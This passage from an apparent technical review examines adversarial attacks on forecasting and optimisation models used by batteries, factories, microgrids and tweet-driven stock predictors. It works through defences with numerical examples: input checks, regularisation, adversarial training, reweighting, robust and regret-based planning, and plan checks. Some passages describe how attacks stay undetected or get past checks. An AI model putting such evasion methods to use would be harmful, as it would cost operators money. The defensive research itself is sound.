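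White-box access should, if anything, have made the factory losses larger. But the emulator lets the attacker account for the optimiser, whereas the mirror attack relies on a simple guess about what will hurt the factory. Kortmann and Cramer say a better-designed attack might cost more. Their 90% is therefore the result for one attack, and a stealthy attacker with a better method could leave the factory with less.

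The attack rates explain more of the difference. The 90% figure applies only up to ε = 0.1, while the battery results extend to ε = 1 with no stealth limit marked. The two scales may also differ, since Cramer does not say how the battery's inputs were scaled. If ε was a fraction of each input's full range, and that range covered five standard deviations, ε = 0.1 would mean a change of half a standard deviation, equal to the largest attack on the factories.

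Kortmann and Cramer chose the limit of 0.1 by eye, from plots of the altered inputs for 29 November 2024. They did not test an automatic detector or show the data to operators. The wind-power attacks described earlier allowed changes of 0.15 standard deviations. If losses grew at the same rate between ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.15 as over the wider range, the plants would lose about 8% to 13% of their savings at 0.15, compared with 4% to 7% at 0.1.

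The type of business probably matters too. Cramer's conference abstract, *Adversarial Data in Demand Side Management*, applied gradient-sign attacks to a battery and a chlorine plant. It reports "considerable financial losses", particularly for the battery, but gives no figures. The comparison is useful because both cases used similar price models and the same kind of attack.

Thin margins are one likely reason. At ε = 0.1, the mirror attack raised the four plants' bills by only 0.2% to 0.5% of what they would have paid at constant load. A loss of 0.5% of turnover would cut the two-hour battery's profit by 17%. A real battery could lose a larger share of turnover than a factory, because it can reverse all its trades while a factory can shift only part of its consumption.

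A factory's margin may also be smaller than the table suggests, because the savings cover only electricity. If the aluminium plant spent €250,000 a month on extra maintenance and staff to run flexibly, its net gain would be €55,000, and the €16,800 loss at ε = 0.1 would equal 31% of that gain.

The evidence supports the reassuring conclusion for these factories under the mirror attack at small attack rates, but it does not settle the question for batteries. A direct test would run Cramer's battery with Kortmann and Cramer's price model, using both attacks and the same limits on the inputs.

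### Attacks by other market participants

The attackers in these experiments gain nothing from the losses they cause, but a competitor might. *Adversarial attacks in demand-side electricity markets* (Melendez and Matamala-Aguayo, 2025) models microgrids, small local networks that can generate and trade their own electricity. Some microgrids secretly change the input data of other microgrids and of the market operator.

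The method starts from the optimiser's solution and constructs convincing false ones. Some of these plans are feasible but cost more than necessary, so the victim overpays without noticing. Others appear better than the true optimum but cannot be carried out, so the victim may have to buy a correction at short notice, like the operators with bad demand forecasts in the fifth section.

In the simulations, microgrids could artificially reduce their consumption by up to 12% without setting off an alarm. They could increase this reduction by a further 14% to 22%, depending on how the operator monitored the market. The maximum reduction would then be 26% to 34% if the increase is in percentage points, or about 14% to 15% if it is relative to the original 12%.

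These figures measure electricity use, so they cannot be compared directly with the factories' losses in euros. They show that whether an attack goes undetected depends on the victim's monitoring as well as on the size of the change. More solar generation reduced the impact of the attacks in some respects but introduced new risks.

### One changed word in a tweet

Trading models can also take text as input, and anyone can post text on social media. In *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2022) attacked three neural networks that use tweets and past prices to predict whether a share will rise or fall. Their data covered 88 shares from 2014 to 2016.

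The attacker cannot edit other people's tweets, but can quote one with a small change. In one example, the original tweet said that details of the mining company BHP's planned demerger would be "filled in on Tuesday". The attacker's copy replaced "filled" with "exercised". With both tweets as input, the model's prediction switched from up to down.

The gradient-sign method does not apply directly to text, because an attacker cannot shift a word by 0.1 standard deviations. The attacker has to choose which tweet to copy, which word to replace and which synonym to use. Xie and colleagues treat these yes-or-no choices as fractions, optimise the fractions with gradients, and then convert them back into choices that produce a single altered tweet.

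The table shows how often one changed word reversed a prediction that had been correct.

| Model | Random change | Best of the two gradient-based methods |
|---|---|---|
| Stocknet | 4.5% | 16.8% |
| FinGRU | 5.1% | 16.4% |
| FinLSTM | 11.9% | 19.7% |

Even rates this low can matter, because predictions of daily share movements are barely better than guessing to begin with. The best accuracy reported in the paper is about 60%. If a model is right 60% of the time and an attack reverses 16.8% of its correct predictions, its accuracy falls to about 50%, the same as guessing.

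Changing more words or tweets made the attack only slightly more effective. Replacing the original tweet worked much better than adding an altered copy, presumably because the model no longer received the original.

In a trading simulation lasting about two years, an investor started with $10,000 and bought shares that the Stocknet model predicted would rise. Based on the reported final values, the investor ended with about $7,500 without manipulated tweets and $4,300 with them. The attack added a loss of about $3,200, or 32% of the original investment. But the strategy lost money even without the attack, so holding cash would have been better in both cases.

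The researchers attacked only predictions that would otherwise have been correct. A real attacker cannot know in advance which predictions these are, so they would sometimes turn a wrong prediction into a right one. If the attacks in the trading simulation were limited in the same way, the simulated loss is too high. The three networks are also small and built for this one task, so the results are weak evidence about traders that use large language models, which may respond differently when a word is replaced with a synonym.

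### Prices that react to the plans

The battery, factory and share-trading simulations all value the plans at historical prices, as if the victim's trades had no effect on the market. This is reasonable for a 1 MW factory but less so for a 1,200 MWh battery, which would draw an average of 300 MW if it filled up over four hours.

The assumption also fails when many firms use the same corrupted data. Suppose a false public wind forecast makes many two-hour batteries sell first and buy later. Their sales might lower the earlier price from €50 to €48, and their purchases might raise the later one from €54 to €56. Each battery then loses €90 instead of the €50 it would lose at fixed prices.

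The market's response also changes the profit without the attack. If all the batteries correctly bought first, they might move the prices to €51 and €53, and each would earn €10 instead of €30. The extra loss from the corruption would then be €100 per battery, compared with €80 at fixed prices, so ignoring the market's response understates the damage by a fifth in this example.

False information can also move prices directly. On 23 April 2013, someone hijacked the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured Barack Obama. Xie and colleagues cite a report that the post erased $136 billion in stock market value in 60 seconds. They note that this was an ordinary false story, not an altered input designed to fool a particular model. A simulation with fixed prices would count the losses of traders whose models used the post as input, but miss those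 of anyone else who sold during the fall.

The simulated battery and factory operators also accept whatever forecast arrives, and the factories cannot correct their plans in the intraday market, which Kortmann and Cramer leave for future work. A simple trading rule can change the loss. The battery in *Data-driven Calibration Sample Selection and Forecast Combination in Electricity Price Forecasting* trades only when its forecast profit exceeds €50. If an attack just cancels the forecast profit, the battery stays idle. The operator loses the day's profit but does not lose money on a bad trade.

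## What reduces the loss, and what it costs

When the data are sound, the rule of trading only above a forecast profit of €50 makes the operator miss every trade worth less than that. Similar trade-offs apply to other defences, which include checking the inputs, making the forecaster less sensitive, cleaning up the training data, planning more cautiously, and testing the finished plan before committing to it. Whether a defence pays depends on what it costs on an ordinary day and on how often corruption would otherwise cause a loss.

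### Checking the inputs

A program can reject data that cannot be right, such as sunlight at midnight, a feed that repeats all of yesterday's values, or a file with 24 prices for a day that has 96. These checks barely reduce profit in normal operation, because they rarely reject genuine data.

Rejecting values that are merely unusual is riskier. A rule against prices below −€100 would have kept Finland's accidental −€500 prices from distorting the next day's forecast. But it would also discard genuine price crashes, when a battery can earn the most.

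Comparing a forecast with a second source reveals smaller faults. Suppose two independent wind forecasts each have errors with a standard deviation of 1 m/s, and the operator raises an alarm when they differ by more than 3 m/s. Ordinary errors set off the alarm on 3.4% of days. A fault that makes one forecast 6 m/s too high increases this to 98%, but a change of 0.5 m/s, about the limit in Heinrich and colleagues' wind power attacks, increases it only to 4.5%.

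If the two-hour battery stays idle on every alarm, false alarms cost it about €1 a day (3.4% of €30). The alarm saves €50 each time it stops a reversed trade. On these numbers, the check saves more than it costs if large faults would otherwise reverse the battery's trades on more than about 2% of days.

An operator can often identify a faulty source by comparing it with two others, but not with only one. Suppose three weather services have independent temperature errors with a standard deviation of 1°C, and one develops a fault that adds 10°C. The average of the three rises by 3.3°C, while the median (the middle value) rises by only about 0.6°C. When all three work properly, the median's typical error is 16% larger than the average's. The median doesn't give this protection if two of the services rely on the same broken station.

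### Making the forecaster less sensitive

Regularisation, which penalises large weights during training, limits how far bad inputs can move a forecast. Suppose a linear model's error on a training record is r, and each input may be wrong by up to ε. The largest possible error is then

|r| + ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

Training on this worst case is therefore the same as training on the ordinary absolute error plus a penalty on the weights. Kurtz and van Parys describe a similar standard result for a different limit on the input errors. The equivalence also helps explain why Cramer's LASSO model resisted attacks on a battery but earned less when there were none.

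If every weight in the earlier model with 100 weights of €0.40 is halved, an attack with ε = 0.1 can shift the forecast by at most €2 instead of €4. But the forecast also responds half as much to real changes in the inputs. If the original model correctly forecasts a spread of €1.80 and has no constant term, the model with halved weights forecasts €0.90, so the battery stays idle and misses a profit of €8.

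Adversarial training uses attacked examples instead of a fixed penalty. It chooses the model's parameters θ to minimise the total error after the worst permitted change to each record:

minimise over θ: Σ max{ℓ(m(z + δ), c) : every |δᵢ| ≤ ε}

In practice, the training program runs a gradient attack on a batch of records, adjusts the model to reduce the loss ℓ on the attacked records, and repeats. The loss can measure forecast error or the cost of the resulting plan.

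Xu, Wang and Teng (2024) compared these choices in *E2E-AT*. Their neural network uses weather data to forecast electricity demand on a small test grid. One optimiser schedules the generators using the forecast, and another corrects the schedule once the true demand is known, with a heavy penalty for cutting off customers. The table gives the costs when an attacker can change each weather input by up to 1%, 2% or 3% of its range.

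| Training method | No attack | 1% | 2% | 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan cost, no attacks | 201.6 | 653.6 | 1,188.5 | 1,792.1 |
| Forecast error, 3% attacks | 437.0 | 653.6 | 886.3 | 1,125.5 |
| Plan cost, 2% attacks, half the weight on unaltered data | 203.1 | 438.9 | 790.1 | 1,246.7 |
| Plan cost, 3% attacks only | 239.4 | 448.6 | 705.0 | 1,022.1 |

The model in the third row cost 0.7% more than the one in the first row without an attack and 33% less under a 1% attack. It would therefore save money overall even if 1% attacks affected only 1 case in 140. The model in the last row cost 19% more without an attack, so it would break even only if they affected about 16% of cases.

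The third row may be a favourable draw. A model trained with 3% attacks and the same half weighting did worse than it in every column, so robustness did not rise steadily with the strength of the training attacks. (The paper's formula and table use the weighting in opposite senses, and the labels above follow the table.)

Training against attacks on forecast error more than doubled the cost without an attack, but it is unclear how much of the increase came from training on attacked data. Unlike the first model, this one also minimised forecast error instead of plan cost, and the comparison does not include a model trained on forecast error without attacks.

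Under a 1% attack, decisions based on even the better models cost roughly twice as much as without an attack. The true worst case is higher. On 15 cases, Xu and colleagues used integer programming to find the most damaging input changes exactly, and these led to higher costs than those found by a 30-step gradient attack. Adversarial training still reduced the cost of the exact attacks.

### Giving suspect training records less weight

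None of these methods removes bad records from the training data. Zhang and colleagues' method for noisy training labels, described earlier, gives less weight to records that push plans in the wrong direction. It needs a small set of clean records for judging the plans.

For each clean case v, the method forecasts the prices, finds the optimal plan, and identifies the edge e towards the nearest boundary where the plan would change. The reduced cost influence function (RCIF) estimates how much the reduced cost on that edge would change per unit of extra weight on training record j. For a linear model it is

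RCIF(v, j) = −(e·rⱼ) · κ(zᵥ, zⱼ)

where rⱼ and κ are the fitting error and the similarity of inputs from the influence formula in the second section. A positive value means that the record moves the forecast further inside its present cone.

That is useful only if the present plan is right. The score Ψⱼ therefore averages the RCIF over the clean cases, after reversing its sign wherever the plan is wrong. Record j then receives a weight proportional to

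exp(λΨⱼ)

where λ sets how strongly the scores affect the weights. The model trains again with the new weights, and the process can repeat. A refined version changes the edge for wrong plans, choosing the nearest boundary that the true costs show the forecast should cross.

In the earlier wind-speed model, one false price from a very windy day was €100 too high and cut the forecast spread between a very windy hour and a very calm one by €1.80. Suppose the clean cases are days with the same pattern, on which the battery is right to buy first. With 1,000 training records, the false record scores about −1,800. If λ = 0.001 and the other scores are near zero, its weight falls to 17% of theirs, and its effect on the spread falls to about €0.30. The false record would gain weight if the clean cases were days on which the battery was wrong to buy first, so the clean set has to resemble the days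 on which the operator will use the model.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on random linear programmes and on finding the shortest path across a grid. They added random noise to 20% or 30% of the training labels. The table shows average regret on new, clean cases. The last column shows the share of the damage from noise that reweighting removed.

| Test | Ordinary training | Best reweighting | Clean records only | No corrupted labels | Damage removed |
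|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random programmes | 0.356 | 0.345 | 0.418 | 0.279 | 15% |
| Shortest path, linear model | 1.003 | 0.944 | 0.999 | 0.851 | 39% |
| Shortest path, neural network | 1.432 | 1.396 | 1.421 | 1.345 | 42% |

In the two linear tests, the version that repeated the reweighting five times did best. With the neural network, it did worse than ordinary training, probably because errors in the influence estimates built up. The 42% comes from a simpler version that adjusts the weights once, and an operator would not have known in advance to choose it.

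The linear model also benefited when the true relationship was curved. The share of damage removed rose from 39% to about 50% as the curvature increased.

The main drawback of reweighting is that it needs clean data. The shortest-path tests used 100 clean records alongside 200 or 400 possibly corrupted ones. In another test with 500 training records, Zhang and colleagues varied the clean set from 5 to 150. Ordinary training did best with very few clean records, and reweighting did best with a moderate number. Training on the clean records alone did best when there were the most of them, so an operator with plenty of checked data can discard the rest.

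These results concern noise with no preferred direction. The paper also shows theoretically that records with labels pushed towards a boundary should receive lower scores under certain conditions. It does not test attackers who design records to score well or who have access to the clean set.

### Planning for the worst forecast in a set

A robust optimiser leaves the forecast alone and changes the planning problem. It considers every set of prices p within some distance of the forecast and picks the plan whose worst result is best:

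maximise over x: min{π(x, p) : every |pₜ − ĉₜ| ≤ ρ}

The worst prices for a given plan are easy to find. They are ρ lower in every hour when the plan sells and ρ higher in every hour when it buys. The problem therefore becomes

maximise over x: π(x, ĉ) − ρ(|x₁| + |x₂| + …)

which charges the plan an extra ρ for every MWh it trades.

Suppose the two-hour battery has forecasts of €50 and €54, and each price may be off by €1.60. The guaranteed spread is 4 − 3.20 = €0.80, which is below the wear cost of €1, so the battery stays idle. If the forecast was right, the operator gives up a profit of €30, whereas trading at the worst prices within that range would lose only €2.

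The protection is more valuable when corruption is larger than the set allows. The robust battery trades only if the forecast spread exceeds 1 + 2ρ, which is €4.20 here. Corruption of d = 2.6 changed the forecast spread to −€1.20, so the ordinary battery sold first and lost €50, while the robust one would have stayed idle. On days like this one, the robust plan pays off if such corruption occurs more than 37.5% of the time.

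A slightly smaller set, with ρ = 1.4, works much better on this day. The threshold is then €3.80, so the battery still earns its €30 on sound data and avoids the false trade. The operator would forgo profit only on days with thinner spreads. The cost of a robust plan can therefore jump with a small change in ρ, just as the plan can jump with a small change in the forecast.

*Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize* (Caunhye, Lu and Martin-Barragan, 2026) trains the forecaster to work with a robust optimiser of this kind. It assumes a linear model and limits the possible shift in the predicted costs rather than in the inputs. Input errors pass through the model's weights before they reach the predicted costs, so the limit is accurate only if the weights leave the size of the errors roughly unchanged. Modelling the input errors exactly would make training much harder, because the penalty on the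 plan would depend on the model's weights.

Their training loss compares the robust plan based on the forecast with the robust plan an operator would choose knowing the true costs, so it leaves out the profit lost to caution. At true prices of €50 and €54 with ρ = 1.6, both plans leave the battery idle, so the loss is zero even though the operator forgoes €30. An operator choosing ρ has to measure ordinary profit separately.

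Caunhye and colleagues replace this loss with a convex approximation that a standard solver can minimise. The expected gap between the approximation and the original loss can grow with the size of the permitted shift. They report that, in tests on a network flow problem, their method consistently outperformed the non-robust method on new data and trained more stably.

### When nobody knows how large the error may be

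Choosing ρ is difficult because learned forecasts rarely come with a reliable limit on their errors. Kurtz and van Parys call such forecasts "wild", meaning that they are usually accurate but the only proven limit on their error is enormous. A plan that is robust to errors that large may be useless, while one that covers only the usual errors has no guarantee if a larger error occurs.

Their alternative, globalized adversarial regret optimisation (GARO), considers a range of error sizes. For each size, it calculates the adversarial regret, which is the gap between the cost a plan guarantees and the lowest cost any plan could guarantee. GARO picks the plan that keeps this gap as small as possible over the whole range. It can measure the gap in money or as a proportion of the lowest guaranteed cost.

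For the battery, suppose each price may be wrong by up to G euros, with G above 1.5. If the battery buys q MWh first, it gives up 3(10 − q) euros when the forecast is exactly right. At the largest error, it loses q(2G − 3) euros, while an idle battery would lose nothing. The two amounts are equal when q = 15/G.

| Largest error per price, G | Robust plan with ρ = G | GARO plan | GARO profit if the forecast is right | GARO profit in the worst case |
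|---|---|---|---|---|
| €1.00 | 10 MWh | 10 MWh | €30.00 | €10.00 |
| €1.60 | Idle | 9.4 MWh | €28.10 | −€1.90 |
| €3.00 | Idle | 5 MWh | €15.00 | −€15.00 |
| €5.00 | Idle | 3 MWh | €9.00 | −€21.00 |

At G = €1.60, GARO keeps most of the profit that the robust plan forgoes, in exchange for a possible loss of €1.90. At G = €5, it gives up €21 if the forecast is right and can still lose €21, because no plan does well in both cases. Kurtz and van Parys acknowledge that GARO does not guarantee a small gap, only the smallest one available.

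The battery needs only two comparisons because its worst-case profit falls in a straight line as the error grows. Kurtz and van Parys prove that this shortcut works for linear problems, given suitable measures of the error and the gap. Other problems may require checking a grid of error sizes and solving a separate robust problem for each.

Minimising the largest ordinary regret gives weight to profits that the operator would miss if prices turned out unexpectedly well. With G = €5, a battery operator using this rule would trade 4 MWh and risk losing €28. In the paper's example of placing a delivery hub, the regret-minimising location had a higher adversarial regret at every error size than the location chosen by trusting the forecast. Kurtz and van Parys report that in their experiments GARO gave a better balance between average and worst-case results on new data.

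### Replacing the jump with a slope

The robust battery still jumps between trading 10 MWh and staying idle. Tan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated Learning and Robust Optimization*, use a penalty on the squared size of the plan, so that small changes in the forecast always cause small changes in the plan. They show that this is equivalent to planning for a limited combined error in the costs, once the penalty is set to match. For the battery, the problem is

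maximise over x: π(x, ĉ) − (γ/2)(x₁² + x₂²)

When γ = 0.15 and the forecast spread, S euros, is above €1, the battery first buys (S − 1)/0.3 MWh, up to its limit of 10 MWh. The table compares this battery with the ordinary one when the true spread is €4.

| Corrupted forecast spread | Ordinary plan | Profit | Smoothed plan | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €4.00 (no corruption) | Buy 10 MWh first | €30 | Buy 10 MWh first | €30 |
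| €2.80 | Buy 10 MWh first | €30 | Buy 6 MWh first | €18 |
| €1.20 | Buy 10 MWh first | €30 | Buy 0.7 MWh first | €2 |
| −€1.20 | Sell 10 MWh first | −€50 | Sell 0.7 MWh first | −€3 |
| −€4.00 | Sell 10 MWh first | −€50 | Sell 10 MWh first | −€50 |

The smoothed plan almost eliminates the loss from a narrow reversal, but smaller corruptions that are harmless under the ordinary plan cost €12 or €28 with smoothing. The smoothed plan also trades too little when the forecast is uncorrupted and the spread is small.

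Tan and colleagues train the forecaster with the smoothed optimiser in place. In their transport and portfolio tests, this worked about as well as, or better than, training for the ordinary optimiser and adding the smoothing afterwards. The advantage was clearest with little data, many decisions or a badly fitting model. The better plans often came with larger forecast errors. These gains are against ordinary error and do not show how the method would perform against an attacker.

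### Does decision-focused training help?

Caunhye and colleagues and Tan and colleagues both use forms of decision-focused training, which adjusts the forecaster to reduce the regret of the resulting plans. The gradient of regret is zero almost everywhere, so most decision-focused methods train on a smooth approximation of regret or of the optimiser.

The evidence that decision-focused training protects against corruption without a robust optimiser is mixed. *On the Robustness of Decision-Focused Learning* (Farhat, 2023) tested ten decision-focused methods and a two-stage baseline, which trains on forecast error alone, against two gradient-sign attacks at rates of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.15. One attack was designed to increase forecast error, and the other to increase regret by using the gradient of each method's own smooth approximation.

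The results depended on the problem. In the knapsack test, a linear model estimated the value of each of the 48 half-hours in a day on the Irish electricity market, and the optimiser chose the most valuable set within a capacity limit. Models with the lowest initial regret changed least under the attack on forecast error and most under the attack on regret, while those with the highest initial regret showed the opposite pattern. For example, SPO, a well-known method, resisted the attack on forecast error but not the one on regret.

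Farhat suggests that models that have learned to find good plans also give an attacker better information about how to spoil those plans. Alternatively, a badly trained model's smooth approximation may point the attack in an unhelpful direction, so that the model looks robust only because the attack was weak. This may have happened with TimeMoE.

Farhat measures robustness by how little a model's results change, so a model whose regret stays at 20% ranks above one whose regret rises from 5% to 12%, even though an operator would prefer the second. The two-stage baseline was among the most stable models in one knapsack test, but it faced only the attack on forecast error because it had no approximation of regret to attack. An emulator like the one in Cramer's battery study could have supplied that approximation.

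Most models were stable under both attacks in the other two problems, which were a portfolio with a risk limit and no short positions, and a shortest-path problem on maps from the game Warcraft. Farhat links this stability to low forecast error, because models seem safer when their good plans come from accurate forecasts. Consistent with this, the least stable model on the Warcraft maps had the largest forecast error.

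Forecast error cannot be the whole cause, because multiplying every forecast value in the knapsack test by ten would not change any plan, even after the same change to the inputs. The portfolio's limits on risk and short positions may also have helped keep it stable.

Xu and colleagues show that a low plan cost on sound data does not by itself protect against corrupted inputs. Their model trained on plan cost without attacks had the lowest cost of any model on unaltered inputs, but changing the inputs by 1% more than tripled that cost. Decision-focused training helped only when the training data included attacks.

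The same study tested errors in the optimiser's own data, in this case the electrical properties of power lines. Random errors of up to 5% raised the ordinary model's cost from 201.6 to 267.2. A model trained against deliberate errors of up to 15% in the line data had a cost of 214.0 with or without those random errors. That is 6% more than the ordinary model's cost on sound data, but ordinary faults alone could make the extra cost worthwhile. Training against line errors of up to 5% also reduced the harm from attacks on the weather inputs.

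Poisoning has received less attention. Farhat cites 2023 work by Kinsey and colleagues that produced effective poisoning attacks on decision-focused models. The noisy-label tests by Zhang and colleagues give some evidence on accidental faults. They took an ordinary model trained on corrupted records and fine-tuned it on the clean ones with a decision-focused loss. Fine-tuning left regret unchanged at about 1.00 when the model suited the data. It reduced regret by 5% to 8% when the true relationship was curved, compared with 15% to 17% for reweighting.

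### Checks on the plan itself

The last chance to catch a bad plan is just before the operator commits to it. The simplest check is a volume limit, which could have stopped the accidental Finnish offer, equal to about half the country's consumption. A volume limit is less useful against a plan that is normal in size but trades in the wrong direction. Capping the two-hour battery at 5 MWh halves the loss from a reversal, from €50 to €25, but also halves the ordinary profit, from €30 to €15.

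A loss limit stops trading after a run of bad results, so it acts only after money has been lost. Suppose the operator stops when losses over the last four days reach €100. A fault that reverses the battery every day triggers the limit on the second day. But a sound plan can also trigger it. In the earlier example where the later price was equally likely to be €60 or €48, the best plan lost €30 on half of all days. Four such losses in a row would trigger the limit, which happens in 1 of every 16 four-day periods. Each idle day after that costs an average of €30. The limit should also take effect between days, so that it never leaves the battery empty halfway through a plan.

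Re-solving the problem with a slightly altered forecast can give a warning before any loss occurs. The most informative change lowers the price in every hour when the plan sells and raises it in every hour when the plan buys, which is the worst case the robust optimiser uses. If the new plan trades in the opposite direction, the original plan depends on a very small difference in the forecast.

Suppose the operator tests the plan by changing the battery prices by €1.20 each, in opposite directions. A corrupted forecast spread of −€1.20 then becomes +€1.20, which reverses the plan. If the operator responds by staying idle, it gives up a forecast profit of only €2 and avoids the €50 loss. The next table compares this check with a robust plan that allows for the same error.

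| Rule | Smallest forecast spread that leads to a trade | Most profit forgone on an honest day | Error per price that reverses the plan when the true spread is €4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | €1.00 | €0 | €2.50 |
| Stay idle if re-solving reverses the plan | €1.40 | €4 | €2.70 |
| Robust plan with ρ = 1.2 | €3.40 | €24 | €3.70 |

The re-solving check gives up little profit because it rejects only trades with a small forecast profit. For the same reason, an attacker who knows about the check can get past it by making the error only 8% larger.

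With a full day of prices, small alterations often change the plan with little money at stake, as when a purchase moves between hours forecast at €50 and €50.40. The operator should therefore value the original plan at the altered prices and compare its profit with that of the new plan. A difference of €4 needs no action, but one larger than the day's expected profit justifies checking the inputs more closely.

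A large corruption can easily pass this test. In the earlier case where d was 26, the forecast spread was −€48, so changing each price by €1.20 would still leave the battery trading in the wrong direction. Comparing the forecast with a second source is much more likely to expose an error that large.
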